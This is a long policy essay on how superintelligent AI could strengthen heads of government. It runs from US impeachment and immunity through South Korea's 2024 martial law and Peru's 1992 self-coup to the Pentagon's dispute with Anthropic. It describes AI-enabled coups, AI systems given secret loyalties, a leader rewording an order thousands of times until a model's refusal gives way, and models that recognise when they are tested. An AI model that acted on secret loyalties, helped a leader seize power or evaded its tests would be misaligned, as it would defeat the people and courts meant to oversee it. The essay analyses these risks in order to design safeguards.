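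The midterm elections of November 2026 showed how little voters may achieve by blaming a president. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats, and guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. Trump was not on the ballot, so angry voters could dismiss only his allies in Congress. His second term runs until January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from winning a third.

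Hamilton's virtues also conflict here, because the public cannot closely watch an executive who acts in secret. The public might learn that a superintelligence had caused a disaster, but it would find it much harder to learn of a successful operation, such as the blackmail of a judge.

Another argument for presidential command is that the president already commands the armed forces, including the nuclear arsenal, and a superintelligence would be one more weapon. The analogy fits an order to disable a foreign missile, but not the system's many civilian uses, which military command never included. The Constitution also divides military power, leaving Congress to declare war, raise and fund the forces, and make rules for them. A president who claimed command of a superintelligence on this basis would have to accept the same limits, and Congress would have to write rules for the system before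 it could enforce them.

### A president who could supervise everyone

The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in a single president. Supporters of unitary executive theory infer that everyone who exercises executive power must do so under the president's control, and that the president may therefore dismiss the heads of agencies. They argue that voters choose the president, not the officials, so an official who resists the president's lawful policy is resisting the voters. Critics answer that Congress creates the departments and often gives a power to a particular secretary. Trump's June and September orders both preserve the authority that law gives to a department "or the head thereof". Under the strong version of the theory, this gives department heads little independence, because the president may tell them how to use that authority.

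No president has been able to fully exercise the control that the office has under the theory, because the executive branch employs about two million civilians and most of their decisions never reach the White House. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *Lawfare* in 2025 that AI could make total presidential control practical for the first time. A superintelligence could read every draft regulation, benefit decision and internal email each night and by morning list the officials who had departed from the president's wishes.

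The system could have this effect without replacing anyone. Officials who knew that it read everything would hesitate to delay a dubious order, and the president would probably learn of a whistleblower before Congress did. The change would happen without any new statute or court ruling, so opponents would have trouble finding an event to challenge. Supporters could fairly say that the system would also expose corruption and petty obstruction, but that benefit depends on the president wanting to find corruption among friends as well as enemies.

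The unitary executive theory does not permit a president to break the law, since the Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". A believer in the theory could therefore accept a law-following AI. The harder problem is whose interpretation of the law it would follow. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's interpretations of law as controlling. An AI built to the same rule would refuse illegal orders only when the president or his appointee agreed that they were illegal. For its refusals to constrain the president, the AI would have to follow the courts, and it would need some instruction to wait in disputes that no court had decided.

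### Removing a president

A president's fixed term gives the country some protection because it ends without anyone having to act. Engineers could do the same with a president's credentials by making them expire at noon on Inauguration Day, provided someone outside the White House controlled the clock. Before that day, the main way to remove a president is impeachment. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but conviction requires two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. The House has impeached presidents four times, and the Senate has never convicted one.

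| President | Year of impeachment | Most votes to convict | Votes needed | Days from the House vote to the end of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Johnson | 1868 | 35 | 36 | 92 |
| Bill Clinton | 1998 | 50 | 67 | 55 |
| Donald Trump | 2019 | 48 | 67 | 49 |
| Donald Trump | 2021 | 57 | 67 | 31 |

The threat of impeachment is a little stronger than its record suggests, since Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 when he expected to be removed. But Nixon lost office because investigators obtained his tapes. If a president's orders were recorded only in the superintelligence that carried them out, investigators would first have to get those records from the president.

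From January 2027 the Democrats could impeach a president without any Republican votes, but to convict they would need 11 more senators than they have. The president stays in office during the trial. Even the quickest one took a month, and it finished after Trump's first term had ended. A president with a superintelligence could spend that month working out what would keep each of 34 senators loyal, which is enough for acquittal in a full Senate.

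Congress could instead leave the president in office and pass a law giving command to someone else. The president could veto it, and by Wiblin's count an override takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House. So if the president objected, Congress would need a much larger majority to take command back than it needed to grant it, unless the original law had an expiry date.

The Twenty-fifth Amendment offers a faster route. If the vice president and most of the cabinet declare the president unable to do the job, the vice president takes over at once. But if the president disputes the declaration, two-thirds of each house must uphold it within 21 days. Nobody has used this procedure against a president. It is better suited to incapacity than to abuse, and the people who would have to start it owe their positions to the president. Several of them, including Vance, Hegseth and Bessent, also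 sit on the Force.

### Immunity for official acts

Once a president left office, the remaining threat was prosecution, which the Supreme Court greatly weakened in *Trump v. United States* in July 2024. It held, by six votes to three, that a former president has absolute immunity from criminal prosecution for using the core powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Private acts have no protection. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival would now be immune. Chief Justice John Roberts thought the dissenters were exaggerating, and argued that presidents would govern timidly if they feared prosecution by their successors.

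Under the ruling, courts may not examine a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official. A president might order a superintelligence to read the messages of opposition politicians to catch a foreign spy or to win an election, and the wording of the order could be identical in either case. A prosecutor who could not ask why the president gave the order would struggle to show that it was a private act.

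Only the president has this immunity. The commandos in Sotomayor's example could still go to prison, which gives each of them a personal reason to refuse, though a president could weaken that reason by promising pardons for federal crimes. An obedient AI has no such reason. The Court ruled for a government in which a president needs the help of people who can be punished. If a superintelligence did their work, the immunity would cover the only person involved. Judges could still order the officials who run the data center to halt an operation, but only after learning of it.

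### A prime minister would be easier to remove

British prime ministers have no fixed personal term. The House of Commons can bring down a government with a simple majority vote of no confidence, without proof of a crime. Removing an American president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which a hostile Congress may not have. James Callaghan's government, which lost a confidence vote by 311 to 310 in 1979, is the only British government to have fallen this way since 1924, because a prime minister usually leads the majority that would have to pass the motion. Members of that majority would also risk their own seats in the election that might follow.

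In practice, those colleagues remove prime ministers. In June 2022 Conservative members of Parliament voted by 211 to 148 to keep Boris Johnson as their leader. A month later more than fifty ministers and aides resigned, he could not replace them all, and he announced his resignation. Liz Truss, his successor, announced hers after about six weeks in office. No president has ever left so quickly under political pressure. Johnson had also paid a police fine while in office for breaking his own government's lockdown rules, and British ministers have no general immunity like the one the Supreme Court created for presidents.

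A superintelligence would threaten this form of removal as well. The resignations of 2022 worked because a government needs ministers to run departments and defend policy in Parliament. If the departments could run without ministers, resignations would put less pressure on a prime minister. The formal vote would still work if a majority dared to use it, but the new prime minister would need to take over the system's credentials the same day.

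Until removed from office, a prime minister may face fewer legal obstacles than a president. Ministers exercise the royal prerogative, a set of powers that once belonged to the monarch personally, and can use it to send troops abroad and negotiate treaties without an act of Parliament. In 2013 David Cameron asked the Commons to approve military action in Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272, and gave up the plan. In 2018 Theresa May joined air strikes on Syria without asking the Commons first. A prime minister could plausibly treat a superintelligence as a means of national defense and begin giving it orders without seeking Parliament's approval.

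British courts limit the prerogative. In a 1965 case about the BBC, the judges held that it was centuries too late for the Crown to acquire new prerogative powers. But existing powers can cover new tools. In 1987 the Court of Appeal let the home secretary supply police forces with plastic bullets and tear gas against a local police authority's wishes, relying partly on an ancient prerogative to keep the peace. Judges can also act quickly for a court. When Johnson had Parliament suspended in 2019, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the suspension was unlawful, 27 days after the Queen had approved it, and members returned the next day. But that suspension was public from the start, and a prime minister's secret instructions to a superintelligence might never reach a court.

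## South Korea's martial law of 2024 and the risk that a leader seizes power

Every lawful way of removing a leader requires a legislature, a court or a cabinet that can still meet. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, sent soldiers and police to stop the National Assembly from meeting. This was an attempted self-coup, in which a leader who lawfully holds office seizes powers that the law denies him. The attempt collapsed in about six hours, partly because many people carried out Yoon's orders slowly, badly or not at all.

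Yoon, a conservative, had faced an opposition majority since he took office in 2022, and his party lost again in the Assembly election of April 2024. The opposition moved to cut his budget and proposed 22 motions to impeach ministers, prosecutors and other officials. At a dinner in March 2024, Yoon reportedly told three security officials that he meant to declare martial law soon. The defense minister, Shin Won-sik, objected. In September Yoon moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, a friend from high school, who helped him plan the decree. Shin's objection may have delayed Yoon by some months, but a president can lawfully replace his ministers.

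South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, after the cabinet has discussed it. But the president cannot suspend the Assembly, and must end martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. Yoon's plan therefore depended on preventing a majority, 151 of the 300 lawmakers, from gathering to vote.

### The night of 3 December

Shortly before 22:30 Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. Nine others heard about the meeting too late or not at all, according to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Several of those present have testified that he announced his decision without asking for their advice. Most of the ministers opposed it. The meeting lasted about five minutes, and at 22:27 he declared martial law on live television. An hour later the martial law commander, General Park An-su,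 banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the press under military control.

Police had closed the Assembly's gates by 23:04. Yoon called the national police commissioner, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade, according to the Constitutional Court's verdict, which appears in English in The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. But lawmakers climbed the fence, some with help from civilians. Lee Jae Myung, the opposition leader, broadcast his own climb live and urged citizens to come to the Assembly. One lawmaker who argued with the police outside recalled that some officers seemed unsure what to do.

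At 22:48 the special forces asked to fly helicopters through the restricted airspace over Seoul. The Capital Defense Command refused several times because nobody would tell it what the flights were for, then gave permission at 23:31. The first helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:50. Without the 43-minute delay, they might have arrived shortly after 23:00, when many lawmakers were still on their way.

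Staff inside had piled furniture against the doors, and they sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. Many of the soldiers had learned their destination only on the way, and some heard about martial law from the news. The soldiers broke windows and entered the building at 00:36 but did not reach the main chamber. The session opened at 00:48. At about that time, Yoon told commanders that the Assembly did not yet seem to have a quorum. The Court found that he ordered them to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people in there". Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, later testified that he had thought the order clearly illegal and had told his troops to stay out of the chamber. He had also kept live ammunition from individual soldiers.

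At 01:02 the 190 lawmakers present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. If the police had kept another 40 outside, the vote would have fallen one short of the 151 needed. Soldiers began to withdraw nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon accepted the result at 04:26.

People had also refused or delayed other orders and requests. Hong Jang-won, the deputy director of the intelligence service, testified that he refused when Yoon told him by telephone to help arrest political opponents. Yoon dismissed him. Cho, who blockaded the Assembly, said that he ignored a request to track politicians' locations because tracking them without a warrant was illegal. The fire service did not act on the interior minister's request to help cut off power and water to news organizations critical of the government. Some of the officers on their way to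 seize the election commission's servers stopped at rest areas, and others ate noodles in a convenience store. But another group entered the commission's headquarters, took the staff's phones and filmed the computer systems.

Many of these accounts come from men who feared prosecution and had reason to exaggerate their reluctance. Cho's refusal to track people is hard to reconcile with his blockade. The Constitutional Court nevertheless broadly accepted the accounts. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to "the passive performance of duties by the military and police".

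The constitution requires a president to consult the cabinet, but this did not stop Yoon. A lower court had convicted Han Duck-soo, the prime minister that night, of calling ministers together to make the decree look proper. In November 2026 the Supreme Court sent back part of the case. The majority held that a cabinet meeting could not have constrained Yoon, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*.

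### Removal and trial

The Assembly's first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on 7 December because most of his party stayed away. A week later it impeached him by 204 votes to 85, four more votes than it needed, with support from 12 lawmakers in his party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea’s Impeachment*. On 3 January 2025 about 200 of his guards and other presidential personnel kept investigators from arresting him at his residence. On 15 January most of the guards stood aside, and the investigators took him into custody. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April by eight votes to none, according to IConnect Blog's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

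A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon maintains that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection, and that he meant to warn the opposition. A seven-year sentence for offenses that included bypassing the cabinet and using his guards to resist arrest is already final. The Supreme Court upheld it in July, in the first of his cases to reach that court, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In its November ruling on Han, the court also called the declaration of martial law unconstitutional and illegal, according to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier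 Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

Lee Jae Myung, who won the presidency in June 2025, promised on the decree's second anniversary to prevent another insurrection through new safeguards, including revising the constitution (The Korea Times' *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv* (2026)). The constitution already forbade most of what Yoon did, so a revision will help mainly if it gives more people the power and the duty to stop orders like his.

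### Peru in 1992, where the army complied

Alberto Fujimori, the president of Peru, succeeded in a self-coup on 5 April 1992. His party, like Yoon's, had no majority in the legislature, but the heads of the armed forces had agreed to his plan. When he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, they quickly declared their support. Soldiers and tanks closed off Congress. Troops confined the leaders of both chambers to their homes, and armed men seized the journalist Gustavo Gorriti. Members of Congress later met elsewhere and swore in the vice president, Máximo San Román, as president, but he commanded no troops. In November a group of officers tried to overthrow Fujimori and failed, and he stayed in power until 2000.

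The two cases also differed in public support and in the emergency each country faced. Peru was fighting the Shining Path guerrillas and recovering from economic collapse, and polls showed that a large majority approved of the dissolution. Yoon's approval rating had fallen as low as 17%, and South Korea faced no comparable emergency. Soldiers live among the public and are more likely to support a president whom their families support. An unpopular leader will usually have more trouble finding people to carry out an unlawful order.

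Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is largely a problem of coordination. Most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers or ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do. Every Peruvian colonel could learn from the joint declaration in Lima that his superiors supported Fujimori. In Seoul, soldiers could watch on their phones as lawmakers climbed the fence and the leader of Yoon's own party denounced the decree. If Singh is right, refusals tend to come in clusters, and a lone refusal may achieve little. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the Beijing protesters, but other commanders led theirs.

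### How AI could replace the accomplices

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many human supporters. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such coups could occur even in established democracies if AI systems surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They trace the danger to AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a few people's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

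A head of government has an unusually good excuse for demanding that an AI workforce be loyal to them alone, since in many countries that person is also commander in chief. In one of the study's scenarios, a government confronting a rival power rushes robots into service before anyone settles whether the law or the head of state comes first. The scenario otherwise resembles the president's route to power in AI 2027. Yoon's human guards showed the same kind of loyalty when they protected him from a lawful arrest, but it lasted only 12 days.

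A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the most likely beneficiary. As in AI 2027, the executive could plant the loyalty through the company's own AI systems and their successors. A head of government might be the victim, giving orders to an army that secretly answered to a supplier. But a president who ran a national project could use the same method to keep control after leaving office. Davidson and his co-authors concede that such deception was crude and easy to discover in 2025. They expect it to become harder to find once AI does most AI research, because fewer people will see how the systems are trained.

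A head of government could misuse exclusive access to AI even if no AI system carried a weapon. He could claim the strongest models for himself on grounds of national security and use them to find gaps in the constitution, write propaganda or choose which opponents to prosecute. In another of the scenarios, a leader arranges a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Yoon's record makes this more plausible. According to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, which relays a Korea Herald report, he is appealing a 30-year sentence over military drone operations against Pyongyang in October 2024. Investigators suspected that the flights were part of the preparation for martial law. Sending drones required a military unit whose members could later testify, whereas a leader with a superintelligence might be able to manufacture a crisis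 alone.

The study's scenarios are invented, so they cannot show how likely any of this is. Singular and secret loyalties in AI require a state to deploy AI widely in its army and government offices, which it could decline to do. Exclusive access requires only that one project be well ahead of the others and that few people control it.

### The same night with obedient machines

Suppose obedient AI systems had replaced the soldiers, police officers and clerks in Seoul, and all treated the president as their commander. Yoon could have told them the whole plan. In reality he hid it because officers might have refused or warned somebody, and the secrecy delayed the helicopters. An airspace system that had been given the purpose of the flights would have cleared them at 22:48.

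Yoon's men wanted to locate 14 people, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Hong and Cho say they refused to help. An obedient system with access to the telephone network could have found most of the 14 before the president finished his speech, and other systems could have detained them on the road. Cameras along the fence could have recognized each lawmaker who tried to climb it. Obedient systems would also have cut off Lee's broadcast, and they would have cut the newspapers' electricity the first time the interior minister asked.

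Perhaps 151 lawmakers would still have reached the chamber, but Kwak's replacement would have entered it as soon as Yoon gave the order. Even a completed vote might have changed nothing. The human soldiers started to leave soon after the vote and long before Yoon gave way, presumably because many of them thought the vote had settled whom they should obey. Machines loyal only to Yoon would have stayed until he dismissed them, so the vote would have been legally binding but no armed force would have acted on it.

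Machines would also have behaved differently toward the crowd. Outside the building, an opposition spokeswoman, Ahn Gwi-ryeong, grabbed a soldier's rifle and asked him if he was not ashamed. He briefly pointed it at her, then walked away. A robot would feel no shame, but it also would not panic and fire by accident. A leader could order it not to hurt anyone, and a self-coup without casualties might provoke less resistance.

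No army can yet replace its soldiers with robots, but a self-coup might not need them, because desk jobs are easier to automate. If AI had handled only the airspace requests, phone tracking and power supply, Kwak and his men would still have faced a choice at the chamber door. But they would have arrived much earlier, when fewer lawmakers and perhaps no speaker were there, so Yoon might have won without soldiers having to drag anyone out.

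A good adviser would probably have told Yoon not to send soldiers at all. His plan was clumsy. He skipped the formal cabinet discussion, did not give the written notice the law required, and issued a ban so broad that his own party opposed it. A superintelligence could have suggested a slower course that gave South Koreans no single night on which to resist. Yoon could have won back the Assembly with better propaganda, prosecuted his most effective critics for real but minor offenses, and filled the courts and the election commission as posts became vacant.

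### How many people have to say yes

Replacing separate people with copies of one AI system could make a leader's unlawful order more likely to succeed. Suppose the order works only if 50 units, such as battalions, police stations or power company control rooms, all comply, and each has a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Fifty copies of one model given the same order and explanation would probably all comply or all refuse. If so, the order would work 95% of the time.

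The figure for humans depends heavily on the assumption that units decide independently whether to refuse, which Singh's account of coordination contradicts. It also assumes that the leader needs every unit to obey. The table varies both assumptions while keeping the average refusal rate at 5%.

| Who carries out the order | Assumption | Chance that the order works |
|---|---|---|
| 50 human units | each decides alone, and all must comply | 8% |
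| 50 human units | the refusal rate is 1% on half of such nights and 9% on the other half | 31% |
| 50 human units | each decides alone, and the plan can survive three refusals | 76% |
| ten copies each of five models | the five models decide independently, and all must comply | 77% |
| 50 copies of one model | all decide alike | 95% |

People who refuse orders therefore protect a constitution much less when a leader has other units to send. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, because these could keep the rest of the army from intervening. The refusals in Seoul mattered so much because the plan had a deadline and nobody else could fill a few posts, such as Kwak's, in time.

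The study recommends that militaries develop their AI with systems from several independent projects. In this example, using five models instead of one lowers the leader's chances only from 95% to 77%. Raising the refusal rate lowers them far more. Because a model behaves uniformly, whoever decides what it will refuse has the advantage. If a single model refused unlawful orders 99% of the time, the leader would succeed once in a hundred attempts, much less often than with 50 independent people.

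### AI that follows the law

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter make the most developed proposal of this kind in *Law-Following AI* (2025), and they want it for high-stakes settings such as government. They call an AI agent whose loyalty has no legal limits a "henchman". They think it is unnecessary to translate particular laws into computer code, as older schemes tried to do, because current models can already read statutes and judgments and reason about them. They would have the law place duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies, and prioritize the core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

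Forethought makes the same recommendation and adds safeguards. Developers should write the rule into the document that describes how a model should behave, ask independent groups to try to break it, and keep logs that somebody reviews. No individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, so the largest orders should pass through several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges.

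Yoon's decree would have been an easy case for a law-following system. The constitution gave him no power to suspend the Assembly, and it protected lawmakers from arrest during martial law unless officers caught them committing a crime. A system asked to publish the decree would have detected that the ministers' signatures were missing. A refusal at half past ten would have been much safer than Kwak's, which came when soldiers were already in the Assembly building. Every copy of the system would also have refused at the same time, so no officer would have had to wonder whether others would join him.

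Other cases would be much harder, starting with those in which the law is in dispute. No court had ruled on the decree that night, and the Constitutional Court took four months to do so. Nearly two years later, the Supreme Court still split nine to three over Han's part in it. Keeping AIs out of ambiguous constitutional crises, as AI 2027 advises, would not settle the matter, because staying out can favor one side. If machines at the Assembly gates had stopped working, the lawmakers would have walked in, but if the machines had already sealed the gates and then waited for a ruling, the lawmakers would have been kept out until April. It would be better to tell the system to prefer whatever keeps the legislature and the courts open, though a leader could still argue about what that required.

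The leader could also look for wording that the system accepts. An officer who receives an illegal order hears it once and may tell others about it. A president with private access to a copy of the model could try thousands of versions of an order, each with a different legal justification, and nobody else would know about the failures. If each version independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being accepted, a thousand attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one that worked. This makes the logs an important safeguard, provided that someone outside the president's office reads them.

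Some of the most useful steps toward a self-coup are legal. Yoon broke no law when he moved Shin and gave the defense ministry to his friend. An order to give an AI secret loyalties may be legal too, as in AI 2027. Governments also have many powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could enforce every minor tax and building rule against his opponents and leave his friends alone. Each case might be legally sound, so a law-following AI would find no reason to refuse unless the law also banned selective enforcement and the AI could see the whole pattern. A legislature could ban the worst of these acts, starting with secret loyalties, but it would have to identify them before the leader's advisers did.

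A leader who controls the legislature can change the law itself. Fujimori replaced the Congress he had dissolved with a new one, which wrote a constitution that allowed him to run for a second consecutive term. Voters narrowly approved it in 1993. A law-following system serving Peru in 1995 would have enforced that constitution, even though it existed only because of the self-coup. Designers could instead make the system follow the law as it stood on some earlier date, but then it would also ignore changes made by a freely elected legislature. Emergency laws raise the same problem more quickly, since in many countries, including the United States, a leader can make previously forbidden actions lawful by declaring an emergency.

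This protection would last only until somebody retrained the system, whereas Yoon had no comparable way to change Kwak's mind. Forethought would train AI systems to refuse to help with such tampering and would secure the models even against senior executives. It also wants oversight bodies to have strong AI of their own. If a president commanded the system, the security would have to hold against him, so he could not have the power to appoint or dismiss the people who approve changes to its training. He would also need a reason to leave those people alone, since a leader willing to send troops into a legislature could send them to a data center. Troops that were copies of the same law-following model might refuse to go, and so might human guards, and requiring the consent of both would be safer than relying on either.

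## Emergency powers and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The company that built an AI system may be able to refuse an order, as may officials, judges and the system itself. Early in 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and the Trump administration tried to cut the company off from the federal government and every military contractor. Claude is not a superintelligence, but the dispute shows how hard the executive can press a company under ordinary law, without declaring an emergency to gain extra powers.

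### The two limits

Most of the history in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

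In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded drafts by email with Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow any lawful use.

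The government objected mainly to a supplier deciding how the military could use its product. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and Trump wrote that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. Voters can remove a president but not a supplier, and missile makers don't approve targets. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had once expected the Pentagon to phone them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. On the government's view, Congress should strengthen the laws on surveillance and weapons if they are too weak.

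Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully hold far more data about citizens than its analysts could read, but an AI could read all of it. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the limits. The telephone call would have been a way to relax a limit.

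Both arguments are reasonable, and the dispute did not have to end in court. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and nobody denies that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but the government did more than stop buying from Anthropic.

### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the limits. Lin thought the threats inconsistent, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Hegseth's defenders could reply that an essential supplier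 is a risk because it might withhold what it supplies, though that would explain only why he wanted leverage, not why he would ban the product.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defense work. By then the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Act, according to Lawfare.

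Agencies obeyed the post within hours. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model for a safety board with binding powers, turned down a request to use Claude.

The formal designation came on 3 March and rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The next day he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic announced a new model called Mythos, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Lin took these dealings as evidence that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

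### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the measures in late March, about four weeks after Trump's post. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

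In Washington, a three-judge appeals panel refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The United States had been at war with Iran since the end of February. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a contained financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. On 25 September, the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary. He did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson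 dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two courts applied different statutes and focused on models at different stages. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it. Katsas was concerned with the design stage, when a company can train refusals into its next model. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin saw no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden restriction. The tests would be much less reassuring with a superintelligence, which might recognize that it was being tested.

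Katsas's reading could also affect law-following AI. A model that refused only illegal orders ought to satisfy a contract for any lawful use. But if it refused an order that the Pentagon considered legal, officials could describe the refusal as a restriction built in by the supplier, and cite this ruling to exclude the supplier.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a statute about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Samuel Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels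 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may still use Claude.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two main ways to direct companies, which Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. (He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though he finds strengths on both sides in the article.) The president can require a company to fill defense orders before all others, which the government does routinely. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities"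 as he thinks national defense requires. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but have hardly used it since, so courts have said little about its limits. Willfully violating the act is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

How much the government could compel from an AI company under the Act depends on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. Priority access to Claude would be easy to justify. A demand for Claude without the two limits is harder to classify. The government could argue that only the terms of sale change and the model stays the same, while Anthropic could argue that it doesn't offer an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favors the government. Forced retraining looks much more like a demand for a new product, and it would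 also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects model training as speech.

An order to hand over the model weights would fall somewhere in between, because the weights already exist but Anthropic sells access to its models, not the weights. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

For a superintelligence, the distinction might depend on how the system was built. If it kept its list of authorized commanders in an ordinary settings file, officials could describe adding a name as a change in the terms of service. If its makers had trained its loyalties into the weights, the same change would require retraining, and the company would have a much better case in court. A developer that wants to make an emergency takeover difficult therefore has both legal and technical reasons to avoid an easily edited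 list.

The Act's main powers expire unless Congress extends them. As of February 2026, they were due to expire that September, but they appear to still be in force. On 22 October, Trump used the Act to support oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, and the same clause sets the expiry date for the funding powers he used and the powers over contracts. If Congress extended these powers, it most likely did so through the stopgap budget law of 2 September, which prolonged various expiring authorities until 11 December, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). If that law covers the Act, Congress must soon extend it again or let it lapse.

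Congress has extended the Defense Production Act many times. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a law for mobilizing industry in wartime into a general tool of economic policy. He writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most such intervention, but oil subsidies are a fair example of his point.

The government can use the Act to pressure companies without invoking it. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behavior. By February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms.

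### How emergencies begin and why they rarely end

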